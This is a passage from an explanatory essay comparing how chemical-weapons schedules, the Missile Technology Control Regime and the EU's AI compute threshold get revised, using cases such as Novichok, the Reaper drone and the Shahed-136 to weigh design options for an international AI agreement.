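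Three lists, called schedules, determine what states must declare and what inspectors visit. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with little peaceful use, such as sarin, and a country may hold no more than a tonne of them in total. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in large amounts, such as phosgene, which manufacturers use to make plastics.

Using a chemical as a weapon is illegal even if the chemical isn't on a schedule. Chlorine isn't on any of the schedules, because water companies and factories need huge quantities of it. Investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the inspections, concluded that a Syrian government helicopter dropped chlorine on the town of Douma in 2018, killing 43 people.

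The Novichok nerve agents, which Soviet chemists developed late in the Cold War, were also missing from the schedules when someone used one against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England in March 2018. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. That October the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of these chemicals to Schedule 1. The OPCW's executive council agreed in January 2019, but Russia objected, so the question went to all member states. In November they accepted both the original proposal and a revised Russian one by consensus. The additions took effect in June 2020, about 20 months after the first proposal, and were the first changes to the schedules.

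Two months later, somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The OPCW found a nerve agent in his blood that resembled the newly listed chemicals but wasn't on the list. The agent still counted as a chemical weapon under the general-purpose criterion, though a treaty that banned only listed chemicals would not have covered it.

The criterion is weaker where the permitted purposes are vague. One permitted purpose is "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes", and the convention doesn't specify which chemicals police may use beyond tear gas. In 2002 Russian forces pumped a powerful anaesthetic into a Moscow theatre where Chechen gunmen were holding hundreds of hostages. About 130 hostages died, most of them from the gas. Russia could present this as law enforcement until 2021, when the OPCW's members decided that spraying such drugs is inconsistent with that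 purpose. Russia voted against the decision.

Permitted stocks can also reach a battlefield. In November 2024 the OPCW reported that samples from a Ukrainian trench, including a grenade, contained CS, a common tear gas that is legal for police but not in battle.

### A missile limit that caught drones

The Missile Technology Control Regime relies more on numbers. Seven governments founded this informal arrangement in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons, and it now has 35 members. Its strictest tier covers any missile or drone that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. Members are supposed to refuse almost all exports in that tier. The weight threshold was based on a fairly simple nuclear warhead, and the range threshold on the distances involved in wars between small neighbouring countries.

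Manufacturers designed missiles to fall just under both limits. Russia's export version of the Iskander missile has an advertised range of 280 kilometres and a payload of 480 kilograms. The version Russia's own forces use flies considerably further.

The regime covered drones from the beginning, but its founders mainly worried about drones that would work like cruise missiles. Twenty years later the United States was flying the Reaper, a large reusable drone that can carry about 1,700 kilograms. The Reaper was in the same tier as a ballistic missile, although the F-16 fighter can carry much more and was regulated far more lightly. China, which is not a member, sold armed drones to Iraq, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates while American companies waited for permission to sell theirs.

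The United States proposed a looser rule for slow drones, but changes to the regime need consensus and the members didn't agree. In July 2020 the Trump administration announced that it would treat drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres an hour as if they belonged to the lower tier. Speed is a sensible way to separate a Reaper, which flies at less than 500 kilometres an hour, from most cruise missiles. In September 2025 the second Trump administration went further and decided to review exports of large drones much as it reviews exports of crewed aircraft.

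The regime has no court and its guidelines leave export decisions to each government, so nobody could stop this. Other members can reinterpret the limit in the same way to suit their own industries. The United States corrected an outdated rule, but it also showed that a member can ignore the consensus requirement to make a sale.

The payload limit has also become too loose for some weapons. Iran's Shahed-136 attack drone carries only about 50 kilograms, far below the threshold for the strictest tier, but can fly well over 1,000 kilometres. Russia has used thousands of drones of this design against Ukraine. Iran is not a member of the regime, but a member that followed its guidelines would have more freedom to export such a drone than a Reaper.

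### Who controls the revision

The European Commission can change the EU's AI threshold of 10^25 FLOP, or add other measures, through a *delegated act*. This is a regulation that fills in or amends details of a law without going through the full legislative process. The Commission must first consult experts from the member states. The act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, objects within three months. Either can extend this period by another three months.

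| Scheme | Who can change it | Who can block a change | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical schedules | Member states, by consensus or a two-thirds vote | More than a third of the states voting | About 20 months for Novichok agents |
| Missile regime | All 35 members together | Any member | No agreement on drones; the United States acted alone |
| EU threshold | The Commission | A majority in the Parliament or a qualified majority in the Council | Three to six months after the Commission adopts the act |
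| MIRI draft agreement | A council led by the United States and China | Either country | Potentially very fast |

The EU's procedure is much faster than the missile regime's because no single member state can block the Commission. It works because EU members have already accepted common institutions and courts. Rival powers have not accepted such institutions, so an international scheme for AI would probably need something closer to the last row. Scher and colleagues keep the number of decision-makers small so that the rules can change quickly. A country outside the council would have to accept limits that the council's two strongest members could later tighten.

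Revising the limits quickly makes it less profitable to design products that fall just within them. Nvidia designed the H20 because it could expect to sell the chip for some time before the American rules changed. But developers also need to know the rules before they spend months and large sums on training a model. Sudden changes can hurt a company that was trying to comply, and they give officials room to favour particular firms. A parliament that ratifies one limit may also not want foreign officials to replace it with another.

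A published timetable that lowered a compute threshold by a fixed proportion each year could reduce the conflict. Everyone could plan for it, but the chosen proportion might be badly wrong. Estimates from Ho's group suggest that keeping pace with better algorithms could mean dividing the threshold by anywhere from 6 to nearly 150 over three years. A timetable would still need an emergency procedure and somebody with the authority to use it.

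The chemical convention depends less on fast revision, since an outdated schedule misdirects inspectors but doesn't legalise a weapon. An AI agreement could follow it by banning certain uses outright and using compute thresholds only to decide whom to inspect. The convention's limits on quantity would have a counterpart too, because a hospital with 20,000 of the fastest AI chips would have to explain why it needed them. Forbidden uses would be harder to prove than with chemical weapons, which can leave traces such as the poison in Navalny's blood. A building destroyed by a missile contains no trace of the software that selected it as a target.
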